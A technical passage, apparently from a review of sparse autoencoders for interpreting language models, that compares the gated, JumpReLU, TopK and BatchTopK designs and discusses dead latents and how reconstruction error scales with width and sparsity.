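$$z_i = \mathbb{1}[g_i > 0]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m_i)$$

Here $g_i$ and $m_i$ are both linear functions of the activation, and the first factor is 1 if the gate score is positive and 0 otherwise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied the L1 penalty only to the positive gate scores. This can shrink the scores without shrinking the output, because the final reconstruction doesn't scale the decoder's directions by them.

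The on/off factor has zero slope, so reconstruction error cannot train the gate through it. The loss therefore has a third term, the error of a second reconstruction made from the gate scores. This term trains the gate to detect features that matter for reconstruction. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate scores don't distort the decoder directions. In experiments, performance fell when this term also trained the decoder.

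Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. For a fair comparison, the ReLU autoencoders had 50% more latents. The gated autoencoders still had better loss recovered at any given L0 at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents for the same loss recovered.

The gate and the magnitude can share the same encoder directions, with a different scale and offset for each latent. This adds only two numbers per latent and performed slightly better than two fully separate encoders. With shared directions, the encoder is equivalent to a single linear readout followed by JumpReLU, a function that sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

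### JumpReLU and a penalty on the count

A threshold can remove interference without weakening the true signal. Suppose interference produces false signals of up to 0.3 when a feature is absent, while the true signal is 1. A ReLU needs a bias of −0.3 to remove the false signals, which also reduces the true signal to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes them and leaves the true signal at 1.

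Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such thresholds with the penalty on $\lVert z\rVert_0$ itself. On any one token, a slight rise in a threshold usually changes nothing. Averaged over many tokens, however, it switches off a few latents whose values lay just above it, so the average loss does have a slope. If $u_i$ is the encoder's value for latent $i$ before the threshold $\theta_i$ acts on it, the slope is

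$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,r_i \mid u_i=\theta_i\,]-\lambda\big)\;p_i(\theta_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the rise in squared error from switching the latent off, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often $u_i$ falls near the threshold. The bracket compares the cost of losing a borderline latent with the price $\lambda$ of keeping it. If the latent reduces the error by less than $\lambda$, training raises the threshold. In the one-feature example $r_i$ is $\theta_i^2$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt\lambda$, which is the cut-off of 0.2 in the table above.

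To estimate this slope, the researchers used a straight-through estimator, a standard method for training through a jump. The autoencoder applies the real JumpReLU when it computes its output, but the gradient calculation treats the jump as a steep ramp of width $\varepsilon$. Only tokens for which $u_i$ falls within the ramp affect the threshold. A very narrow ramp contains few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while a wide one includes tokens that are not close to the threshold. The researchers chose a width of 0.001 for normalised activations. The sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, and all the other weights learn only from reconstruction error.

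One inconvenience is that the trainer chooses $\lambda$, not L0, and may need several runs to hit a desired sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also tried a penalty centred on a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert z\rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2$$

The penalty's slope is zero at the target L0, but more active latents still reduce reconstruction error, so the two can balance at an L0 above the target. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports this problem in transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. The JumpReLU version stalled at an L0 of 452, compared with 360 for the TopK versions, and still had a higher normalised error, at 32.2% against about 27%. In addition, 41% of its latents were dead, meaning they had effectively stopped firing, compared with about 3% for TopK. Many latents died if the penalty made the transcoder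 sparse too quickly. The JumpReLU autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead* had few dead latents, so this failure probably depends on the architecture and the tuning.

JumpReLU also produces some latents that fire very often. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents, up to about 80 fired on more than 10% of tokens, more than in gated autoencoders. These frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret. The penalty adds the same amount to the loss for each firing, however common the latent is, so it does not specifically discourage latents that fire often.

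### TopK and dead latents

TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values, so it needs no sparsity penalty, and the training loss is just the squared error. This avoids shrinkage. Choosing $k$ also sets L0 exactly, which let Gao and colleagues fit error as a function of both width and $k$.

The method comes from Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, who applied it to images. They proved that picking the $k$ largest dot products finds the right set of features if

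$$k\mu \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}}$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two directions, and $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest true values among the active features. For the 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions discussed earlier, $\mu$ is about 0.2, so this guarantees at most two features even if all of them are equally strong. The condition also shows that unequal strengths make the selection harder, because the interference from a strong feature can exceed the signal of a weak one.

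Gradients flow only through the $k$ selected latents. A latent that is never selected gets no gradient, so it cannot improve enough to be selected later. Makhzani and Frey found that with a low $k$, a few units could dominate early in training and leave the others dead. To prevent this, they started with $k$ at 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, which gave every unit a chance to learn.

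Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without precautions. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder direction to equal its decoder direction, and they added a small auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the largest values to reconstruct what the active ones missed. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in their largest autoencoder.

### Fixed or variable numbers of active latents

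TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens surely carry more information than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so $k$ is only the average number of latents per token.

Suppose a batch has two tokens and $k$ is 2. The latent values are 5, 4 and 3 on the first token and 1, 0.4 and 0.2 on the second, and all the directions are perpendicular. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 1 and 0.4 on the second. It drops the 3 and the 0.2, for a total squared error of 9.04. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 1 and drops the 0.4 and the 0.2, for an error of 0.20.

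BatchTopK activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the special marker that begins each text, which carries little information. TopK would have activated $k$ latents on each of these tokens. As in TopK, only selected latents receive a gradient from the main loss, and training needs the auxiliary loss to prevent dead latents.

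With BatchTopK, whether a latent is active on one token depends on which other tokens share its batch. That would be unacceptable when analysing a single text, so after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with one threshold for all latents. They set it to the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept in each batch. This turns the autoencoder into a JumpReLU autoencoder.

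Switching from batch selection to thresholds can increase error. In the transcoders of *Cross-Layer TopK*, where the batch rule also shared latents across layers, the normalised error rose from 27.0% to 29.0% after the switch. However, the average number of active latents also fell, from 360 to 289, so at least some of the extra error probably came from greater sparsity. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces the batch rule with sparsemax, a function that calculates a cut-off from each input's values, so the trainer doesn't have to fix $k$.

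### Changing the number of latents after training

A researcher who has trained an autoencoder might want a more detailed or shorter description of a token without training another autoencoder. Makhzani and Frey found that image classification improved slightly when they used somewhat more than $k$ units at test time. Gao and colleagues tested changing $k$ after training in autoencoders for language models, training with one $k$ and reconstructing with another.

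When Gao and colleagues raised the number of active latents in a trained autoencoder, the reconstruction error kept falling until slightly past the training $k$, then rose substantially. The next-token loss worsened less. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$. The main loss never trains the autoencoder to use the values ranked well below the $k$th, so these may be mostly interference, and adding them puts false components into the reconstruction.

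Their remedy, Multi-TopK, trains for two sparsity levels at once. If $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the squared error with $k$ active latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac18\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

This was enough to keep the error from rising at every number tested, but it slightly increased the error at $k$ itself.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also tests replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. For an ordinary TopK autoencoder, the threshold worked as well as TopK below the training L0 but worse above it. With Multi-TopK, the two performed almost identically both below and above the training L0.

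Similarly, training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak L1 penalty and then discarding the smallest values sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a strong penalty. This may be because a weak penalty shrinks the remaining values less. In the one-feature example, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 reduces each value by only 0.05, while a $\lambda$ of 0.4 reduces it by 0.2.

### How the methods compare

Researchers usually compare methods by the lowest error each one reaches at each L0, a curve called the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. Gao and colleagues found that at a width of 32,768 latents, TopK had a better frontier than ReLU and about the same one as gated encoders. It also beat ProLU, an earlier threshold method that estimates the gradient differently from *Jumping Ahead*. At an L0 of 128, TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with width. Anthropic repeated part of the comparison in June 2024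 and also found that gated and TopK autoencoders performed similarly, and both clearly better than those with an L1 penalty.

The ranking among the newer methods is less settled. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK, often slightly better, and consistently better than gated encoders. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower error than both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On the Gemma model, though, JumpReLU did less damage to next-token prediction at $k$ = 32 and 64, and BatchTopK did less only at $k$ = 16.

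*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* gives more recent figures for autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B. TopK had a mean squared error of 3.11 with 20 active latents and 2.50 with 40. The paper's own design, initialised from TopK, had errors of 3.09 and 2.47. Reconstruction therefore depended far more on the number of active latents (L0) than on which of these two methods was used. Doubling L0 cut each method's error by about 20%, while the two methods differed by about 1% at the same L0.

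A better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction also hasn't made individual latents noticeably easier to understand. In the gated study, raters scored latents 0, 1 or 2 for interpretability without knowing which method had produced them. Gated latents averaged 0.13 points higher than ReLU latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In *Jumping Ahead*, five raters judged 405 latents and found JumpReLU, TopK and gated ones similarly interpretable.

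End-to-end training keeps the ReLU and the L1 penalty but minimises the change in the language model's predictions instead of the activation error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that end-to-end training and gated encoders each roughly halved the number of latents needed, compared with a standard ReLU autoencoder. It also notes that nobody had compared the two methods under matched conditions or tested whether combining them would add their gains together.

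### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, published the recipe that Anthropic was using. It combines JumpReLU with a penalty that approximates the count by a smooth function:

$$\lambda\sum_i \tanh\big(4\,z_i\lVert d_i\rVert\big)$$

For a decoder direction of length one, a latent value of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.96, and anything above 1 adds almost exactly 1. The penalty rises steeply for weak latents and is nearly flat for strong ones, so it can switch off weak latents without shrinking strong ones much. The gradient through the jump trains all the weights, whereas *Jumping Ahead* uses it to train only the thresholds.

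Much of the recipe is meant to prevent dead latents. Training starts with about 10,000 latents active on each input, and $\lambda$ rises steadily from zero until the last step, similar to Makhzani and Frey's gradual reduction of $k$. Conerly and colleagues found it extremely helpful to add a further small penalty that gives latents a gradient when they don't fire. They presented the recipe as informal advice and had not tested each choice separately.

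Google DeepMind kept JumpReLU for its next open collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* used a quadratic penalty for deviating from a target L0 and a second penalty on latents that fire too often. A strong version of the second penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The training also used the Matryoshka method, which makes the first latents in the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own.

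Both JumpReLU and BatchTopK were still in use in 2026. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Qwen3 models with target L0s of 80 and 160. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) follows the training recipe of Gao and colleagues but selects latents with BatchTopK, at $k$ = 80. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both methods and still includes the older ReLU autoencoders. It had to try six strengths of the L1 penalty for the ReLU autoencoders, but simply specified 80 or 160 active latents for BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

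Public collections now often offer several sparsity levels for the same layer. *Gemma Scope 2* has target L0s from 10 to 150, and most autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) come in versions with 50 and 100 active latents.

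## How reconstruction error scales with sparsity and width

Letting more latents fire on each token (a higher L0) or widening the autoencoder can lower reconstruction error. A higher L0 makes each token's description longer, while a wider autoencoder can keep it short but has a larger dictionary, which takes more compute to train. OpenAI and Anthropic measured these effects in large studies in 2024, and researchers have since tested parts of their results on open models.

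### OpenAI's experiments

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. The autoencoders reconstructed residual stream activations from three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models. The researchers expected layers this late to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

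In a scaling study, training length matters as much as width, because a wide autoencoder trained too briefly can look no better than a narrow one. Gao and colleagues handled this in two ways. In some experiments, they fixed the amount of compute and looked for the lowest error that any width could reach with it, which is how laboratories usually plan language model training. This lowest error followed a power law in compute, although the smallest autoencoders were off the trend. In other experiments, they set no compute limit and trained each autoencoder until its error had almost stopped falling. These converged runs show the best error the method can reach at a given width and $k$.

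They considered the fixed-budget approach harder to justify for autoencoders than for language models. A language model's loss measures the quality of its predictions, which is what people want from it. But people use an autoencoder for its latents, and a wider autoencoder can reach a lower error simply because it has more latents to choose from.

Training wide autoencoders to convergence takes a lot of compute. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an autoencoder eight times as wide needs about 3.9 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about eight times as much compute to process, so total compute rises about 31 times. The number of tokens per latent falls by about half. Gao and colleagues note that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually get almost no training signal.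 They did not have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder to convergence, so they left it out of the converged series.

### A formula for the error

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the normalised MSE of their converged GPT-4 autoencoders:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_n\ln n+\gamma\ln k\,\ln n} \;+\; e^{\,\zeta+\eta\ln k}$$

The first term is the part of the error that a wider autoencoder can reduce. The second is a floor that depends only on $k$. Adding this floor substantially improved the fits, possibly because part of each activation is noise with no structure to learn.

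| Constant | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | −0.50 | Sets the overall size of the reducible error |
| $\beta_k$ | 0.26 | Effect of $k$ on the reducible error, before the interaction |
| $\beta_n$ | −0.017 | Effect of width on the reducible error, before the interaction |
| $\gamma$ | −0.042 | Interaction: width helps more at higher $k$, and the reverse |
| $\zeta$ | −1.32 | Sets the overall size of the floor |
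| $\eta$ | −0.085 | Lowers the floor slowly as $k$ rises |

The same formula is easier to read as powers of $n$ and $k$:

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-a(k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}, \qquad a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k$$

The exponent $a(k)$, which measures how quickly the reducible error falls as width increases, is 0.16 at $k$ = 32 and 0.22 at $k$ = 128. Nearly all of its value comes from the interaction between $k$ and width.

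At any realistic width, the reducible error falls as the number of active latents, $k$, rises, because the interaction term outweighs the positive $\beta_k$. With 131,072 latents, the reducible error scales as $k^{-0.23}$. It would rise with $k$ only below about 490 latents.

For $n$ = 131,072 and $k$ = 32, $\ln n$ is 11.78 and $\ln k$ is 3.47. The exponent of the first term is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, which gives a reducible error of 0.220. The exponent of the floor is −1.320 − 0.295 = −1.615, which gives 0.199. The total is 0.419. The same calculation for three other cases gives:

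| Width $n$ | $k$ | Reducible error | Floor | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.36 |
| 1,048,576 | 128 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.28 |

### Four times the active latents or eight times the width

Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 cuts the error by 20% in the narrower autoencoder and 22% in the wider one. Making the autoencoder eight times wider cuts the error by 15% at $k$ = 32 and 17% at $k$ = 128. Quadrupling the number of active latents therefore reduces the error more than increasing the width eightfold. At $k$ = 32, the narrower autoencoder would need about 2.4 million latents, or 19 times its width, to match its error at $k$ = 128.

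This is partly because of the error floor, which a wider autoencoder can't reduce. At $k$ = 32 the floor is 0.20, almost half of the narrower autoencoder's error. More active latents reduce both the floor and the error that depends on width, although the floor falls slowly.

A rough count of information also helps explain the difference. With 131,072 latents, it takes about 426 bits to specify which 32 are active. Making the autoencoder eight times wider adds three bits per active latent, or 96 bits in total. Raising $k$ to 128 instead adds about 1,030 bits and gives the decoder 96 more values.

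Raising $k$ also adds little compute. The encoder has to calculate a value for every latent on every token, whatever $k$ is. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips the inactive latents in most other steps, so this calculation accounts for much of the remaining compute. The main drawback of raising $k$ from 32 to 128 is that a person has to read four times as many latents per token. The formula doesn't account for this extra reading, so it can't be used to find the best $k$.

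The formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the dimension $d$ of the activations. As $k$ approaches $d$, the error should fall almost to zero, because $d$ independent directions can reproduce any $d$-dimensional activation exactly. But the formula's floor at $k$ = 4,096 is still 0.13, even if $d$ is also 4,096. Latents can also become less selective at large $k$. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that many latents fired on a large share of tokens at $k$ = 512, which is two thirds of the model's 768 dimensions.

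### Larger language models

Gao and colleagues also held $k$ at 32 and varied the size of the language model. Autoencoders for larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased. A width that works well on a small model may therefore leave much more error on a large one.

More recent results on open models show the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on three sizes of Qwen3. The best ones explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model may represent more features. Its activations also have twice as many dimensions (4,096 versus 2,048), so the same number of active latents covers a smaller share of them.

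### Width at fixed sparsity in newer studies

The main experiments of Koriagin and colleagues used BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. They held $k$ at 32 and trained on 1.28 billion tokens:

| Width | Variance explained | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 65.3% | 0.347 |
| 32k | 68.1% | 0.319 |
| 64k | 70.3% | 0.297 |
| 128k | 72.0% | 0.280 |

Each doubling of width helped less than the one before, with gains of 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points. Koriagin and colleagues fitted these results with a formula that separates the effect of limited width from that of limited data:

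$$\text{variance explained} = E_\infty - A\,n^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

Here $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of training activations, with repeats counted for less, and the other letters are fitted constants unrelated to those in OpenAI's formula. The fitted ceiling $E_\infty$ is 76.0%, which corresponds to a floor of 0.24 at $k$ = 32, close to the 0.20 for GPT-4. The ceiling is an extrapolation because the widths in the study span only a factor of eight.

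In a side experiment, a JumpReLU autoencoder with only 32k latents settled at an L0 of about 100 and explained 76.3% of the variance after 640 million tokens, slightly more than the fitted ceiling for an infinitely wide autoencoder at $k$ = 32. The method also differed, so the comparison is not exact. But TopK and BatchTopK both explained about 68% at the same width and $k$ = 32, so most of the improvement probably came from the extra active latents.

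The study also confirmed that wide autoencoders need more varied data. The smallest one stopped benefiting from new activations after 20 to 40 million, and the largest after 160 to 320 million. Beyond that point, repeating old activations worked almost as well as collecting new ones. The widest autoencoder also improved from 71.1% to 72.0% when training was extended from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens, while the narrowest barely changed. Comparing autoencoders after a small, fixed number of training tokens therefore understates the benefit of width.

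### Differences between layers

OpenAI's formula describes one layer of GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) tests how well the same form fits 844 JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, which cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had autoencoders of only two widths, too few to estimate an error floor, so the paper first fits a simpler formula without one.

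The benefit of width varied considerably between layers. Across three layers of the 2B model, the fitted exponent at an L0 of 50 ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, so quadrupling the width would reduce the error by 15% to 27%. A higher L0 lowered the error at every depth, but the layers that were hard to reconstruct at one L0 were also hard to reconstruct at the others. Zaher and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the shape of the activations in each layer.

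Five sixths of the way through the Gemma models, the exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the GPT-4 value comes from a formula with a floor, while the Gemma fits had none. Fitting a curve without a floor to the values of OpenAI's formula at 16,384 and 65,536 latents would give an exponent of only about 0.10. When Zaher and colleagues added a floor for the three layers of the 2B model, they got exponents of 0.38 to 0.40, about twice the GPT-4 value. The law's constants therefore do not carry over to other models, though its general form may.

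Uneven training makes the exact Gemma numbers uncertain too. Google trained the wider autoencoders for longer, but not in proportion to their width. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the autoencoder with 128k latents had a higher error than the one with 16k. That should not happen if both have converged, since the wider one could match the narrower one's error by using the same 16k latents and leaving the rest inactive.

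Newer public collections offer more combinations of width and sparsity. McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. For each Gemma 3 model, it includes residual-stream autoencoders at four depths, with 16k, 64k, 256k and 1 million latents and target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. On the 1-billion-parameter model, higher L0 and greater width both improved reconstruction, but McDougall and colleagues did not fit a scaling law to these results.

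*Qwen-Scope* is less suited to separating the effects of sparsity and width. For its mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, it pairs 32K latents with $k$ = 50 and 128K latents with $k$ = 100. A lower error in the larger version could come from either change. For the other models, each layer has two values of $k$ at a single width, so researchers can measure the effect of $k$ but not of width.

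### Anthropic's fixed-penalty studies

Anthropic's 2024 studies kept the sparsity penalty fixed instead of the number of active latents. In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues studied autoencoders on the residual stream of a four-layer language model. They measured success by the training loss:

$$\text{MSE} + 5 \times \text{L1}$$

The fixed coefficient of 5 sets a price for activity, and L0 can settle wherever the trade-off is best. The resulting L0 differs from one model or layer to another, as their tests of autoencoders with 131,072 latents show:

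| Activations | L1 coefficient | L0 | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 39 | 0.066 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 70 | 0.125 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 82 | 0.095 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33 | 0.163 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 |

On the residual stream, lowering the L1 coefficient from 5 to 2 raised L0 from 33 to 82 and cut the error by 41%. The GPT-4 formula gives a 14% reduction for the same change in $k$. The models differ greatly in size. A weaker L1 penalty also reduces shrinkage, so some of the 41% comes from more accurate latent values rather than from the additional latents.

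In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, again with an L1 coefficient of 5. All three had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance.

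Templeton and colleagues also studied how to divide a compute budget between the number of latents and the number of training steps. Compute depends on the product of the two. With the best division, the loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of latents and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to choose how long to train the 34-million-latent autoencoder.

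### Fixed k and fixed penalty answer different questions

With $k$, the number of active features per input, held fixed, a scaling curve shows reconstruction error at equal sparsity. If a wider autoencoder is better, the whole improvement appears as lower error. This makes $k$ the natural variable to control when studying the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

When the penalty coefficient is fixed, a scaling curve shows how far training can lower the combined loss from reconstruction error and latent activity. A wider autoencoder can use its extra latents to reconstruct more accurately, activate fewer latents, or both. The curve is useful for planning a training run, but two points on it may have different L0s. Losses also cannot be compared across penalty coefficients, because changing the coefficient changes what the loss measures.

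The fixed-penalty loss can also stay almost the same when sparsity changes a lot. When Conerly and colleagues halved the number of latents and trained for twice as long, the squared error and the L1 term each changed by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%. By the GPT-4 formula, a 30% cut in $k$ from 32 would raise the error by about 6% at a width of 131,072, so keeping the error nearly constant is an improvement, which a study at fixed $k$ would have detected.

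OpenAI's formula gives 72% of variance explained for a million latents at $k$ = 128, while Anthropic reported at least 65% with up to 300 active latents. These figures are not directly comparable because the laboratories used different language models, layers and ways of scaling the activations.

### Dead latents at large widths

Scaling curves normally use the total number of latents, but some of them may never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents rose steeply with width:

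| Total latents | Dead | Live latents, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic increased the number of latents 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold. The April 2024 recipe had left fewer than 1% of latents dead in earlier runs, so a method that prevents dead latents at one scale can fail at another. OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder, with 7% of its latents dead, had about 15 million live ones, more than Anthropic's autoencoder, which was twice as wide.

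Width makes the problem worse because more latents share a limited number of active places. On average, a latent fires on a fraction $k/n$ of tokens. At $k$ = 32, that is one token in 4,096 for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, but one in about 524,000 for one with 16.8 million. Some latents fire far more often than average, so the rest fire even less often. A latent that rarely fires also rarely gets a gradient from the main loss.

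Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss for dead latents breaks this cycle and adds only about 10% to training compute. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same loss with the same weight, and almost all of its autoencoders finished training with a negligible number of dead latents. But they have only 32K to 128K latents, and dead latents are much easier to avoid at that size than in autoencoders with millions.

Very low L0 can cause dead latents even at moderate widths. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features, found more dead latents in BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 15, despite the auxiliary loss, and the increase was larger in Matryoshka versions. These latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which may mean that training had settled into a poor solution.

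This definition can also count useful latents as dead if they fire rarely. A latent for a concept that appears once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead in a sample of 10 million, even if it worked perfectly. Very wide autoencoders are supposed to find rare concepts, so the 65% may include some useful latents, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

### Why lower error does not prove better features

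There is a good reason to want a wide autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the wider an autoencoder generally has to be to give it a latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed how this could produce a power law. Suppose that each feature is either present or absent, that one latent captures it completely, and that the $i$th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+s)}$. An autoencoder with $n$ latents should learn the $n$ most common features. The error from all the others is then proportional to

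$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-(1+s)} \approx \frac{n^{-s}}{s}$$

In this account, each new latent learns a new feature, so lower error means that the autoencoder has captured more features. GPT-4's exponent of 0.16 at $k$ = 32 would mean that a feature's frequency is almost inversely proportional to its rank, much as it is for words.

An autoencoder can reduce its error without finding new features. In the extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k$ = 1 reconstructs everything perfectly, but each latent represents a whole activation rather than a feature within it.

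The colour example shows how this happens. Suppose activations lie at random angles on a circle in the plane, and the latents' directions are evenly spaced around it. The autoencoder can use only one latent per activation, so it picks the one with the nearest direction and gives it the best value. With three directions, the average normalised error is 29%. It falls to 2.3% with 12 directions and 0.03% with 100, although the plane still has the same three colours.

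When red and green are both active at value 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with 12 directions can have a latent pointing exactly that way, so it reconstructs the activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. The correct description uses separate red and green latents, which reconstruct the activation equally well but with an L0 of 2. The single latent is therefore sparser, but it obscures the fact that two colours are present.

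An autoencoder can give common combinations of features their own latents, but it couldn't do this for every combination in a language model. If 32 of 10,000 features are active at once, there are more than $10^{92}$ possible combinations, even ignoring the features' values.

Michaud and colleagues studied features that vary along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. They trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller arcs. If dividing a feature this way reduces error more than learning rare features does, a wide autoencoder may use most of its latents on a few common features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features because of a single feature of this kind.

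The total error would follow a power law in this case too, so we can't tell from a smooth scaling curve whether new latents are capturing new features. Michaud and colleagues did not establish which case applies to real language models. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features vary in this way, the problem may be small.

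An autoencoder can also learn fewer distinct features than its width suggests because some of its latents are duplicates. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divided a large autoencoder into smaller ones and trained a router to send each activation to one of them. On GPT-2 small at $k$ = 32, this design often needed only about a tenth of an ordinary TopK autoencoder's compute to reach the same error. At equal width, however, its error was higher. About 5–10% of its latents had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in the TopK autoencoders, because several of the smaller autoencoders had to represent the same features.

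Measures of latent quality do not always improve when reconstruction does. Gao and colleagues found that wider autoencoders generally did better on their tests of latent quality. But when Koriagin and colleagues gave their autoencoders more varied data, reconstruction improved while absorption became more common at widths of 32k and 64k. In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Conerly and colleagues warned that the link between training loss and useful latents is imperfect and may not hold at sufficient scale.

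In *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to one of the Gemma Scope 2 collections, Google generally recommends a width of 64k or 256k and a target L0 of 30 to 60. The collection also offers a width of 1 million latents and L0s of up to 150, so the recommendation is not simply based on the lowest error.

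## Why some error remains at any width

Scaling fits for sparse autoencoders need a constant term because wider autoencoders improve less than a pure power law predicts. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, also needed a constant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives their fit for the normalised MSE:

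$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives an error of 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at about a million. The constant makes up 85% of the error at the larger width.

The constant is an extrapolation rather than a proven limit, since unlimited latents could cover every possible activation. But the number of latents needed grows extremely fast as the gaps between them shrink. If activations vary along 15 independent directions, halving the gap between neighbouring latents takes about $2^{15}$, or 33,000, times as many. The constant therefore represents error that falls too slowly with width for anyone to remove it by training a larger autoencoder.

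### Noise as a possible cause

To test whether noise could cause the floor, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small. Based on the exponents they measured, making the autoencoder eight times wider reduces the error by about 8% on the noise (exponent 0.04) and 42% on GPT-2 small's activations (exponent 0.26). Noise could therefore produce something close to a floor, although this experiment doesn't show that language models' activations contain such noise.

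The number of active latents matters more for noise than width does. A rough calculation for noise in 3,584 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 9B's activations, assumes latents with random directions and gives the active ones their best values:

| Latents | Active latents | Share of the noise reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 60 | 13% |
| 1,048,576 | 60 | 22% |
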